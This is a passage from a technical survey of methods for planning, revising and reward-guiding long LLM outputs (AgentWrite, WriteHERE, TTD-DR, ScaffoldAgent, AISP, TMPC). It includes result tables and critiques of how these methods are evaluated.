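| | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality | Length score, over 4,000 words | Quality |
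|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one call | 65.5 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite, in order | 77.3 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, in parallel | 79.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 80.9 |

The outline clearly helps with documents above 4,000 words, and in a separate test it extended GPT-4o's output to about 20,000 words. For a document like the bus report, the benefit is smaller and quality drops by almost three points. Small differences in quality are weak evidence, though, because each length band has only about 30 requests and the same model writes and judges the documents.

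Writing in parallel lowers quality more, especially coherence, because each call's input includes the outline but none of the other sections. Some research agents restrict the input further. The section-writing prompt in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) contains the research question, the report's title, one piece of the outline and the evidence for that piece, along with an instruction to write a self-contained section. The model then can't check whether another section has already defined a term or given a different figure. In the bus report, the costs section could be based on all 100 buses charging overnight at the depot while the charging section describes a depot with room for only 40, and the contradiction wouldn't be visible in either section alone.

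Writing the parts in order makes such a clash easier to avoid, but the model can't go back and fix an earlier part. If the depot turns out to be too small when the model is writing about charging, it must either repeat the mistake or contradict the costs section. AgentWrite also never looks anything up, so any figure that isn't in the user's request comes from the model's training or is invented. Bai and colleagues noticed that the finished texts sometimes restated earlier content and often included added summaries, which is a natural result of writing each part as a small essay.

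### Changing the plan during writing

An outline written before any research can't reflect what the research finds. *WebWeaver* (2025) therefore alternates between searching and revising the outline, and attaches the relevant pieces of evidence to each section before writing starts. WriteHERE, the method of Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outlining*, continues to plan while it writes. It sorts all work into retrieval, reasoning and composition, meaning searching, thinking and writing:

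1. Start with one task, which is to write the whole document.
2. Among the tasks whose prerequisites are complete, choose the one closest to the top of the plan.
3. If the model can do the task directly, it does so and stores the result. Otherwise, it divides the task into subtasks, labels each with one of the three types, and suspends the original task until they are done.
4. Repeat until no tasks remain.

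After each series of searches, a reasoning task must summarise the results, and when a writing task is divided, the last part must also be a writing task. In one of the paper's examples, a 5,000-word story about a couple in a mountain cabin, the plan first divides the writing into parts of 1,200, 1,500, 1,300, 500 and 500 words. It then splits the 1,500-word part into three 500-word scenes, each with its own design step.

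For the bus report, WriteHERE might reach the charging section after writing 1,500 words and divide that section into a search for the depot's electrical capacity, a calculation and a writing task. If the search shows that the depot can charge only 40 buses, WriteHERE can change its plan and recommend buying the buses gradually. The costs section is harder to fix because, although Xiong and colleagues define writing tasks to include revising existing text, their published algorithm has no explicit step for reopening a finished task.

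The story experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without further training. The main competitor was Agents' Room, in which four agents plan a story and five others write it. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each pair of 2,000-word stories 14 times, seven in each order. Xiong and colleagues converted the verdicts into scores using the Davidson model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties.

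| Overall score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no plan | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Agents' Room | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| WriteHERE | 2.14 | 2.85 |
| WriteHERE, whole plan made at once | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| WriteHERE, no task types | 0.72 | 0.51 |

WriteHERE performs worse than Agents' Room when its task types are removed, so dividing tasks repeatedly isn't enough on its own. WriteHERE's advantage also depends on length. In a separate comparison on 60 prompts suited to long stories, the two systems did about equally well on more than half of the prompts at 2,000 words, but WriteHERE did better at 4,000 words, and its lead grew at 8,000.

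In a test on 100 report requests, o1-preview graded each report from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including depth. With GPT-4o, WriteHERE scored 4.79 for depth, compared with 4.30 for STORM, which researches a topic and then writes from a fixed outline. WriteHERE's search agent scored 3.74 without the recursive planning. None of the four criteria covered accuracy, repetition or consistency between sections.

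Those faults appear in the paper's sample texts. In the cabin story, shadows reach out "like grasping fingers" in two separate scenes, and the room twice "performed a lazy spin". A sample report on the language model DeepSeek R1 explains five times, across four sections, that the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It repeats the estimated training cost in three sections. It also presents R1's 97.3% on MATH-500 as ahead of the leading models, then gives the older GPT-4's score as 98.2%. That implausible figure has a citation, so linking a claim to a source doesn't guarantee the claim is right.

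### Revising a complete draft with new evidence

Google's Test-Time Diffusion Deep Researcher (TTD-DR) makes early mistakes easier to correct by starting with a complete draft. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no additional training:

1. The model writes a research plan that lists the topics to cover.
2. It writes a rough version of the whole report, mostly from what it already knows.
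3. It reads the draft and the plan and writes a search question about something missing or doubtful.
4. It searches the web and summarises the answer.
5. It revises the draft using the answer. Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to 20 times.
6. It writes the final report from all the answers and revisions.

The name refers to diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. Here the "noise" is missing or inaccurate content, and "denoising" is an ordinary request to revise.

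TTD-DR also uses a procedure called self-evolution to improve the individual steps. For long reports, the model generates five versions of each search question and three of each answer, then merges the versions of each, whereas best-of-N would keep only one. A judge model also scores and criticises the plan and the report, and each gets one revision.

In the bus report, a search in the tenth round could reveal the depot's limit. The costs section, the charging section and the recommendation already exist by then, so one revision could correct all three. The table compares the procedures at the halfway point, which for TTD-DR is after 10 of 20 rounds.

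| | AgentWrite | WriteHERE | TTD-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plan fixes | Content, order and length of all six parts | Main sections and their lengths, plus the subtasks for charging | Topics to cover |
| Text in memory | First 1,500 words | First 1,500 words | Complete draft |
| Other material in memory | The request | Search summaries, conclusions and unfinished tasks | Ten search questions and their answers |
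| What can easily change | Wording of the last three parts | Content and division of the last three sections | Any sentence |
| Typical fault in the text | Restated points and extra summaries | Facts and images repeated across sections | Loss of earlier material |

A judge preferred TTD-DR's reports to those of OpenAI Deep Research on 69.1% of 205 research questions and on 74.5% of the business questions in a second set, DeepConsult. The basic agent, which used the same base model without self-evolution or a running draft, won on 39.4% and 24.5%. Adding self-evolution raised these rates to 60.9% and 59.8%, gains of 22 and 35 percentage points. Revising a draft, the paper's central idea, added another 8 and 15 points. The split might have been different if Han and colleagues had added the two in the opposite order.

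The system seems to make better use of early searches when it keeps a running draft. After nine rounds, the version with a draft already contained 51.2% of the final report's information and scored 4.2 points higher than self-evolution did with 20 searches.

These win rates depend on a weak judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with human raters 60.8% of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time. Han and colleagues also don't adjust for the length of the reports, and OpenAI's system uses a different base model from TTD-DR. The comparisons between versions of TTD-DR use the same base model, so they are better evidence for the method than its lead over OpenAI's system.

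### What revision removes

A model that can change any sentence can also make good ones worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents to revise their reports and checked each version against a list of points that the report should cover. Each request was to add or correct one specific point, change the format, or simply reflect and revise. They counted a point as broken if the revised report covered it less well than before.

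| Agent | Requested point fully covered | Points broken, content request | Points broken, format request | Points broken, "reflect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
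| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The 16–28% that Chen and colleagues report matches each agent's average over the three kinds of request, but the results for content requests alone are much worse. After a request to add or correct one point, four of the five agents covered less overall on all three sets of questions. A user who checked only for the requested change would usually find it and might never notice what had disappeared.

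LangChain's agent has the highest rate after content requests, and its design may be the reason. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) explains that the agent repeats all its planning, searching and writing for every revision, so nothing guarantees that an old paragraph will survive. More careful prompts and a separate revision agent didn't solve the problem in Chen and colleagues' tests. Over as many as four turns, agents also undid their own earlier changes.

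It's unclear how far this applies to TTD-DR, which may revise a report 20 times. TTD-DR keeps every search answer until the end, so the final report can restore a fact that an earlier revision dropped. However, Han and colleagues don't report how much content is lost between drafts. In the bus report, a simple safeguard would be to list the points in each draft and reject any revision that drops one without a reason.

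### Testing an outline by writing from it

A good outline doesn't necessarily lead to a good document. In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, Song (2026) ranked seven writing procedures by the quality of their outlines and again by the quality of the resulting texts, and found only a moderate correlation between the two. The evidence is weak because the text comparison used few samples and the same model wrote and judged everything. The procedures also had to extract outlines from existing texts, which is a different task from planning a new text.

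ScaffoldAgent, the method of Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaffoldAgent*, tests an outline during research by writing trial passages from it. In each round, the model picks a section and either divides it, merges it with an overlapping one, or updates its purpose and evidence. The program then scores the change on the new evidence it found, the structure of the outline, and a trial passage. To choose the next section $v$, it maximises

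$$-\bar u(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_v}}$$

Here $\bar u(v)$ is the average score of past changes to the section, $n_v$ is the number of times the program has worked on it, and $N$ is the total for all sections. The rule favors sections with low scores or few visits, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose that after 20 rounds the charging section averages 0.4 over four visits and the costs section has scored 0.7 on its only visit. With $c = 0.3$ the program returns to charging, but with $c = 0.5$ it works on costs.

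This brings outlining closer to reward-guided planning, but here the score determines which section to work on next and when to stop. The published procedure has no step for undoing a change that scores badly, so the change stays in the outline until a later round repairs it.

The stopping rule has a weakness too. ScaffoldAgent stops when the average improvement over the last $k$ rounds falls below a threshold $\epsilon$. Because each improvement is the difference between two consecutive scores, the intermediate scores cancel:

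$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t}(U_i - U_{i-1}) = \frac{U_t - U_{t-k}}{k} < \epsilon$$

The decision therefore depends on only two scores, which may belong to different sections. One poor change to the charging section could end the process while the costs section still needs work.

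## Predictive control applied to text

A plan made before writing starts can turn out to be wrong halfway through. Engineers who steer robots and vehicles have the same problem with planned routes, and one of their standard solutions is model predictive control (MPC), which makes a new short plan at every step. Two recent methods adapt MPC to test-time alignment. AISP applies it to the numbers inside the base model, and TMPC to drafts and pieces of drafts.

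### Plan, act, plan again

At each step $t$, an MPC controller goes through the same cycle:

1. It observes the current state $s_t$, such as a car's position and speed.
2. It uses a model of the world to predict what would happen over the next $H$ steps under many possible sequences of actions. $H$ is the horizon.
3. It picks the sequence with the highest predicted utility $J$.
4. It carries out only the first action of that sequence, then returns to step 1. The horizon now reaches one step further than before.

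The choice in step 3 is

$$a^*_{t:t+H} = \arg\max_{a_{t:t+H}} \mathbb{E}\big[\, J(a_{t:t+H}, s_{t:t+H}) \mid s_t \,\big]$$

The short horizon keeps the computation manageable. With ten possible actions at each of fifty steps, there are $10^{50}$ complete sequences. A controller that looks three steps ahead compares 1,000 sequences at each step, or 50,000 in total, but it can't detect a dead end four steps away.

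Replanning after each action also protects against errors in the model of the world. If the car skids, the next plan starts from where the car is. For text, the next state is certain, so replanning can correct only wrong predictions of how the base model would continue or how the reward model would score the continuation.

*Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2025) presents Predictive-Decoding, the most literal adaptation of model predictive control (MPC) to text. The method looks ahead at possible continuations and uses them to reweight the model's probabilities for what to write now, so it is a form of guided decoding with rollouts. AISP and TMPC depart further from the original form of MPC and start from a version that combines several plans.

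### Averaging the candidates

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Grady Williams and colleagues introduced in 2015, samples action sequences at random and predicts the reward of each. Instead of choosing the best one, it takes a weighted average:

$$a = \frac{\sum_i e^{r_i/\lambda}\, a_i}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\lambda}}$$

Suppose a controller has tried turning a wheel by 0, 1 and 2 degrees, with predicted rewards of 1, 2 and 2.5. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights are $e^1 = 2.72$, $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^{2.5} = 12.18$, and the weighted average is $(7.39 \times 1 + 12.18 \times 2)/22.29$, or about 1.42 degrees. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 gives 1.99, close to the 2 degrees with the highest predicted reward. Raising it to 10 gives 1.05, close to the unweighted average of 1.

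These are the same exponential weights as in the target distribution $\pi^*$, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. If the candidates come from the base distribution, their weighted average approaches the mean of the target as the number of candidates grows. *Plan2Align* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the TMPC paper, gives the rule with a minus sign in the exponent. That would be right if the symbol in the exponent were a cost, but elsewhere in the paper it is a utility to maximise.

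Averaging works when good actions lie close together. If a car can pass a tree on the left or right, the average of the two routes hits the tree. With text, the problem is more basic, because no sentence lies halfway between "Blot the stain with cold water" and "Call a professional cleaner".

### AISP: averaging inside the model

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, average vectors instead of words. At each position, the second-to-last layer of a language model outputs a vector called the pre-logit. The last layer turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their method, AISP, which they revised in 2026, adds noise to the pre-logits and learns which noise leads to good answers:

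1. For every position $t$ in the answer, draw a random vector $v_t$ from a bell curve centred on $u_t$, which starts at zero. Add it to the pre-logit and take the token with the highest score. Repeating this to the end gives one complete answer.
2. Generate $n$ answers this way and score each with the reward model.
3. Replace every $u_t$ with a weighted average of the vectors used at that position.
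4. Repeat for $\kappa$ rounds, then return the highest-scoring answer from any round.

The weight of answer $i$ is

$$w_i \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{r(x, y^{(i)})}{\lambda} \;-\; \frac{1-c}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t^\top v_t^{(i)}\Big)$$

The first term is the same as in MPPI, and the second corrects for a bias that the procedure creates. Once $u_t$ moves away from zero, most new noise points in the same direction, so without a correction each round would count the preferences from earlier rounds again. Subtracting the overlap between $u_t$ and $v_t$ also keeps the answers closer to what the base model would write. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the setting $c$, between 0 and 1, weakens the correction to keep the calculation stable.

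Kanai and colleagues prove that best-of-N is a special case of AISP. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the highest-scoring answer gets all the weight, so a single round of AISP amounts to choosing the best of $n$ noisy answers. In their tests, AISP generated 32 answers in each of 32 rounds, and best-of-N chose among the same total of 1,024. AISP had the highest average reward in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and reward model.

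GPT-4, used as an outside judge, favored AISP less clearly. It compared AISP with best-of-N on 100 sampled prompts for each combination, with results averaged over three trials. On SHP, a Stanford dataset of human preferences, AISP's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by an average of 7.6 points. On HH-RLHF the average lead was 2.5 points, and of the six combinations, two were exact ties and AISP narrowly lost one. So AISP is clearly better than best-of-N at raising the reward model's score, but much of the increase doesn't show up as better answers on HH-RLHF.

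The average reward of all the answers in a round, not only the reward of the best one, rose from round to round, so the program was shifting the whole distribution toward better answers. It's a little surprising that the averaged vectors carry any useful information, because one changed token near the beginning can make two answers diverge, so that their vectors at position 40 belong to unrelated sentences.

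AISP needs no training, whereas Kong and colleagues collected data from 349,000 prompts to train RE-Control's value function. Neither method works on models with private weights. AISP has to run its rounds one after another. One round of 32 short answers took 7.75 seconds on an A100 graphics card, so 32 rounds would take about four minutes. Best-of-1,024 would take about as long on that card, but with enough hardware it can generate all its answers at once.

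### Why TMPC works with pieces

TMPC picks out good pieces of earlier drafts and prompts the base model to write a new draft around them, rather than averaging the drafts. This needs only ordinary access to the model, and the reasons given for it have changed over time. The original release of *Plan2Align* (2025) covered only paragraph translation and gave a practical reason for keeping only the good parts, which was that a small model has too little capacity to make use of a prompt containing all its earlier translations.

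The argument had become more general by the time the paper reached ICLR. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe existing methods as "either too local or too coarse". They conclude that a method should work with pieces of intermediate size, because token-by-token decisions suffer from the curse of horizon and whole-response rewriting suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

The claim about long horizons holds for only some token-level methods. A long horizon makes token-level control noisy or computationally demanding, but not impossible. RE-Control trains its value function with the Bellman equation, which ties the value at each token to the estimate at the next. An error near the end of an answer can pass back through all the earlier estimates, and errors have more steps to build up in a longer answer. ARGS has no value function, so this buildup can't explain its unreliable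 scores for unfinished text. Complete rollouts avoid both problems at any length, but they take a lot of computation. AISP is a more direct counterexample. It intervenes at every token and gets only one score at the end, yet it earns more reward than best-of-N.

The number of possible drafts is astronomical, but revision methods don't search them evenly, because the base model gives almost all of them a negligible probability. The best of ten drafts can outscore a fresh draft up to 91% of the time, regardless of draft length. TPO also improves whole answers in a couple of rounds.

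Length does cause trouble when several parts have to be good at once. Suppose an answer has three parts and each independently turns out well 30% of the time. All three turn out well in only 2.7% of drafts, so getting such a draft takes 37 attempts on average. A program that could recognise and save each good part would have all three after five or six drafts on average. With ten parts, the program would need about nine drafts, compared with about 170,000 if all ten had to be good in the same draft. This is the best argument for working with pieces, and it doesn't depend on either curse.

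The calculation assumes that the program can tell which parts are good and that those parts will still be good when combined. One draft about the wine stain might begin by blotting with cold water, while another begins by mixing a baking soda paste. If the program joins the opening of the first to the ending of the second, the user reads "now apply the paste" without having been told to make one. TMPC tries to prevent this by having the model rewrite the combined text instead of just joining the parts.

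### The algorithm

TMPC calls a saved piece a subgoal and stores it in a limited subgoal buffer, $\mathcal{B}$. The published algorithm runs as follows:

1. The base model writes a complete first draft.
2. The program divides the draft into segments and gets a score for each.
3. Segments that score above a threshold $\alpha$ go into the buffer. When it is full, better segments replace worse ones.
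4. The base model writes $K$ complete new drafts, each from a prompt that contains subgoals from the buffer.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The program then returns the highest-scoring complete draft from any round.

For a buffer with room for $k$ segments, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$\mathcal{B} \leftarrow \text{top}_k\big(\mathcal{B} \cup \{\, s : r(s) > \alpha \,\}\big), \qquad y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{B})$$

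*Plan2Align* keeps a list of the best $k$ segments for each position in the response, then draws one at random from each list to build the prompt. With three positions and three stored segments for each, it can assemble 27 different starting texts. The draw is random so that the new drafts differ from one another.

For long answers, Wang and colleagues generate a first draft and then run three rounds of three drafts each, for ten generations in total. Each draft in a round uses a different system prompt, an instruction that sets the model's general behavior. One prompt asks for a more concise and clear answer, another for more detail and information, and the third for better balance and structure.

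The description of the segments is inconsistent. It specifies three segments of equal length for every draft but also sets the segment length at three sentences, and both can hold only for a nine-sentence answer. A 30-sentence answer could be split into three segments of ten sentences or ten segments of three. The choice matters because smaller segments allow more combinations but give the reward model less context.

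The threshold for long answers is $\alpha = 4$. Ordinary answers from the base model average about 3 on the same reward model, so the threshold should keep out most first attempts. Wang and colleagues usually set it near the score of a preferred answer, and warn that the buffer fills slowly if the threshold is too high and lets in poor segments if it is too low. Because scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, the same threshold may admit everything for one question and nothing for another, leaving the next drafts with nothing to build on.

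### What counts as a subgoal

The definition of a subgoal changes with the task, and so does the way TMPC scores it.

| | Translation | Long answers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | Translation of a span of source sentences | Segment at a given position in an answer | Program that passes at least one test |
| Source of the score | Reward model, separately for each span | Reward model, one score for the whole answer | Number of tests passed |
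| Form in the next prompt | In parentheses after the original sentence | One segment per position, with gaps to fill | Complete program and its test result |
| Instructions that vary | Literal, precise or vivid style | Concise, detailed or balanced answer | Hints about what to try |

Translation fits the idea best because every piece of the output corresponds to a piece of the source. Wang and colleagues give an example using three sentences from a Chinese novel. The first draft translates them as spans A, B and C, which contain one, two and four English sentences respectively. Only A and C score above the threshold, so the buffer holds A, an empty slot and C.

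The model then translates the whole passage again with A and C in its prompt. The new middle section is a single smooth sentence about a character who must have been confident that he could retreat safely. The model also rewrites span C, turning the first draft's four sentences into one. "Keeping" a span therefore means including it in the prompt, and the model is free to rewrite it. The model can then repair a bad transition, but it can also make a good passage worse. The program returns the best complete draft from any round, so it can discard a harmful rewrite if the reward model gives that draft a lower score.

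Matching the spans is harder than the example suggests. *Plan2Align* uses overlapping windows of three source sentences, and an automatic procedure has to work out which English sentences belong to each. In the sample prompt, a Chinese sentence lists the furniture in a room, and the program has wrongly inserted an English sentence about a girl in a white robe between the two chairs and the cabinet. The translation at the next stage still lists the furniture correctly, so a misplaced subgoal doesn't always spoil the translation. To limit such errors, the program inserts only six segments in the first round and one more in each later round. At the end, the model polishes an assembled translation.

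Long answers have no source text to divide, and their scoring is much coarser. According to *Plan2Align*, the reward model gives each response a single score, which the program copies to every segment. If a draft has a good opening and a muddled ending, both get the same score, so the program can't keep the opening and reject the ending. It can only mix segments from drafts that scored well as a whole. The large saving calculated above depends on recognising good parts, so it doesn't apply to this version of the method.

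One of the paper's examples has this problem. A user asks about the first Renaissance fair, and the model writes three answers. All three pass the threshold, so all their segments enter the buffer, including an empty one from an answer too short to fill three positions. The next prompt combines segments from different answers, and two of them begin with the same sentence saying that the first fair is a matter of debate. When the model rewrites the answer, it removes the repetition but adds that the fair has become an annual tradition with thousands of visitors, which none of the three drafts mentioned. The rewrite is therefore partly a new draft and can introduce new errors.

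A good piece of code may be useless outside the program it came from, so TMPC does not use segments for programming tasks. It generates three programs in each of five rounds and treats any program that passes at least one test as a promising state. Wang and colleagues say in one place that the buffer stores the system prompt that led to such a program, and in another that it stores the program itself. They seem to mean the program, because the prompt they print includes the best program so far, the number of tests it passes, and an instruction to rewrite it completely.

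In their example, the task is to write a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. The first program checks whether the number is itself a perfect square, and passes one test out of three. A later program keeps all of that code, adds a loop and passes two. Wang and colleagues say that partial success captures promising algorithmic structure, but the example only weakly supports this. A whole number is a difference of two squares unless it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and searching for a perfect square doesn't lead toward that rule. With only three tests, a program can also pass one by luck, as a function that always returned "false" would if a test expected that answer.

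The code version is also hard to reconcile with the argument about dimensionality. Each subgoal is a whole program and each new candidate is a complete rewrite, so this is the kind of whole-response search that TMPC was supposed to avoid. It may still work well, since test results give more information about a program than a reward model's single score gives about an essay. But its success wouldn't be evidence for working with pieces of intermediate size.

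### How far this is predictive control

TMPC keeps the broad MPC cycle of generating candidates, scoring them and planning again. It drops two features that define MPC: irreversibly carrying out the first action of each plan, and planning over a horizon that moves forward with each step. TMPC can instead change any sentence until the last round, and every draft covers the whole text.

| | MPPI | AISP | TMPC |
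|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Action sequences with random noise | Complete answers written with noisy pre-logits | Complete drafts |
| Horizon | Next $H$ steps | Whole answer | Whole answer |
| How candidates combine | Weighted average of actions | Weighted average of noise vectors | Rewriting around the best pieces |
| Commitment after each plan | First action | None | None |
| Window moves forward | Yes | No | No |

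Kanai and colleagues use a fixed window in AISP because the remaining answers become too similar once a moving window has fixed the first tokens. Whether TMPC uses a moving window is less clear, because there are two different accounts of it. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe a program that samples short candidates for the next segment from the prompt and the text so far, and then regenerates that segment. This would be MPC in the ordinary sense, with a moving horizon. But the published algorithm and the worked examples all use complete drafts.

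Wang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the name with the algorithm by treating a segment as an action "executed in hindsight". The program carries out the action by finding a good segment in a finished draft and saving it to the buffer. The next plan then starts from a new state, the prompt plus the buffer. On this reading, the process advances with each round, regardless of position in the text.

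The reading is coherent, but it stretches the meaning of "executed". A car can't undo a turn, but the program can replace a subgoal in the next round and the model can rewrite it at any time. The method also loses MPC's main computational saving, because every rollout is as long as the full answer. Wang and colleagues use "MPC" even more loosely. One of their baselines, "vanilla MPC", is what most people would call iterative refinement: it feeds the best complete draft back to the model and asks for improvements.

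Evolutionary search describes TMPC more closely. An evolutionary program keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the best, recombines their parts, makes random changes and repeats. In TMPC, the buffer is the population and the threshold selects from it. TMPC recombines drafts by putting the opening of one before the ending of another, and the different system prompts supply the variation. The main difference is that a language model rewrites the result, so it can fix clashes between the two parts that simply joining them would leave in place.

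The choice of name affects what a developer should worry about. A developer who thinks of TMPC as MPC might try a longer horizon or a better predictive model, although the horizon already covers the whole text. Thinking of it as evolutionary search would instead lead them to check whether the parts are compatible and whether the population has become too uniform. In the Renaissance fair example, the population is too uniform. All three drafts open with the same sentence and name the same town and year, so if the town were wrong, combining their segments could not correct it.

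## Effects on long responses and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tested TMPC, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, on three tasks: answering conversational prompts, translating passages of Chinese fiction, and writing short Python programs. TMPC did well on most of their measures, but some of those measures have little to do with whether a long text is coherent.

### Measuring the quality of a long text

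The simplest measure is average reward, the mean of the reward model's scores over a set of test prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one answer scores 0.25 higher than another, the reward model predicts that a person would prefer it 56% of the time. But TMPC and best-of-N both use this score to choose their answers, so a high average mainly shows that the search found answers that the reward model scores highly.

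Wang and colleagues trained the reward model for long answers on the 6,000 HH-RLHF pairs with the longest preferred replies. It picked the preferred reply in 83.78% of validation pairs, which is surprisingly accurate for such noisy data, since InstructGPT's reward models reached about 72%. The selection of the pairs may partly explain this. Each pair was chosen because its preferred reply is unusually long, so the rejected reply will often be shorter, and a model can do well by picking the longer one. If the reward model learned to do this, asking for more detail would raise an answer's score whether or not the answer improved.

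Two other measures need no reward model. Coherence is the similarity between an embedding of the prompt and an embedding of the answer, an embedding being a vector that represents a text's meaning. It can show that an answer has wandered off the topic but not that its fifth paragraph contradicts its second. Diversity measures repetition:

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-word sequences in } y}{\text{all } n\text{-word sequences in } y}$$

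In "blot the stain, blot the stain", three of the five word pairs are distinct, as are three of the four triples and all three four-word sequences, so the score is $0.6 \times 0.75 \times 1 = 0.45$. A text that never repeats a word pair scores 1.

A judged win rate comes from a model that compares two answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth, level of detail and several other qualities. Such judges tend to favor longer answers, and asking them to consider detail probably increases that bias. The TMPC comparison follows the ARGS paper's protocol, which, unlike AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, doesn't correct for length.

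Translation needs a different measure because a document has many sentences, and the translator may merge, split or skip some of them. COMET, a widely used metric, is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation, but its training data consists of single sentences. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025), which shares authors with the TMPC paper, introduced SEGALE to apply such metrics to texts of any length. The paper found a strong correlation with human judgments, and the scores stayed reliable when a translation added or left out text. The version of COMET that results is SEGALE-COMET. *Plan2Align* describes the scoring in these steps:

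1. A program splits the translation into sentences and matches them to the sentences of the source.
2. It groups the matched sentences into overlapping windows of three.
3. COMET scores each window against the source and a human translation.
4. A window with text on only one side gets zero, and the final score is the average over all windows.

The share of unaligned sentences is the percentage that the program could not match to anything in the other text. A high share means the translator skipped parts of the source or added sentences of its own.

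### Conversational answers

The test used the 1,024 HH-RLHF prompts with the longest preferred replies, which run to about 1,024 tokens. TMPC generated its usual ten answers to each prompt over three rounds. In the table, SFT means fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't need a comparison with the starting model.

| | Average reward | Coherence | Diversity |
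|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.95 | 0.616 | 0.794 |
| SFT | −0.91 | 0.619 | 0.314 |
| SimPO | 3.56 | 0.615 | 0.789 |
| DPO | 3.95 | 0.621 | 0.721 |
| RAIN | 1.19 | 0.618 | 0.766 |
| ARGS | 2.24 | 0.616 | 0.770 |
| Best draft fed back ("vanilla MPC") | 4.08 | 0.636 | 0.789 |
| Best-of-10 | 4.18 | 0.616 | 0.799 |
| Best-of-20 | 4.36 | 0.617 | 0.796 |
| TMPC | 4.60 | 0.645 | 0.799 |

TMPC gets the highest reward while generating half as many answers as best-of-20. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead of 0.24 over best-of-20 means its answer would be preferred 56% of the time, and its lead of 1.64 over the base model means 84%. The differences in coherence are small, and diversity is almost the same as the base model's.

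TMPC's average reward was 4.359 after one round, 4.533 after two and 4.595 after three. It matched best-of-20 after the first round, having written only four answers. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-N would need nearly 60 answers to reach 4.595. This is a rough extrapolation from its scores at N = 10 and N = 20, but it suggests that rewriting helps more than just drawing extra samples.

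The third round adds 0.06, which corresponds to a preference of 51.5%. A stopping rule based on these averages would probably end refinement after two rounds, or after one if time were short.

These results don't show that a reader would notice the improvement. GPT-4, a more independent judge than the reward model, preferred TMPC's answers to those of both DPO and best-of-20 on the same 1,024 prompts. With that many prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about three percentage points, small enough to detect a modest lead. Answer length is a bigger concern than sample size, because one of TMPC's three system prompts asks the model for a more detailed and informative answer, and the reward model and GPT-4 may both favor such answers. The reward model agreed with GPT-4's preferences 75.71% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it is well aligned with GPT-4, but a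 shared bias toward long answers would also produce agreement.

### Translation

The passages come from Chinese novels in the WMT'24 literary translation benchmark and contain up to 1,024 tokens each, usually 20 to 30 sentences. To train a reward model, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o translate 2,000 passages into each language. MetricX-24, a Google model that rates translations without a human reference, picked the best and worst of the three translations. COMET, which scores the results, is separate from both MetricX and the reward model that guides generation, so the scores are better evidence than the average rewards on HH-RLHF.

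Each cell below gives the SEGALE-COMET score, followed by the percentage of unaligned sentences. *Plan2Align* gives these scores under an earlier name, CW-COMET.

| | English | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.36 (10.47%) | 88.97 (4.43%) | 86.28 (4.19%) |
| SFT | 93.54 (0.34%) | 93.47 (0.19%) | 89.11 (1.92%) |
| DPO | 90.23 (1.33%) | 93.48 (0.00%) | 82.15 (6.62%) |
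| Best-of-60 | 90.97 (3.58%) | 82.74 (10.78%) | 84.86 (3.89%) |
| Best draft fed back | 88.50 (6.04%) | 90.32 (2.91%) | 73.84 (19.55%) |
| TMPC | 94.62 (0.00%) | 91.73 (2.40%) | 91.53 (1.19%) |
| GPT-4o | 94.58 (0.10%) | 94.54 (0.00%) | 93.74 (0.00%) |

TMPC clearly improves on the base model in all three languages. In English, it also beats SFT, DPO and TPO, which scored 88.81. In German, it trails SFT and DPO by about 1.7 points. In Russian, it beats the fine-tuned models but not TPO. Wang and colleagues say on their conference slides that TMPC outperforms fine-tuning methods such as SFT and DPO in translation, but this is wrong for German.

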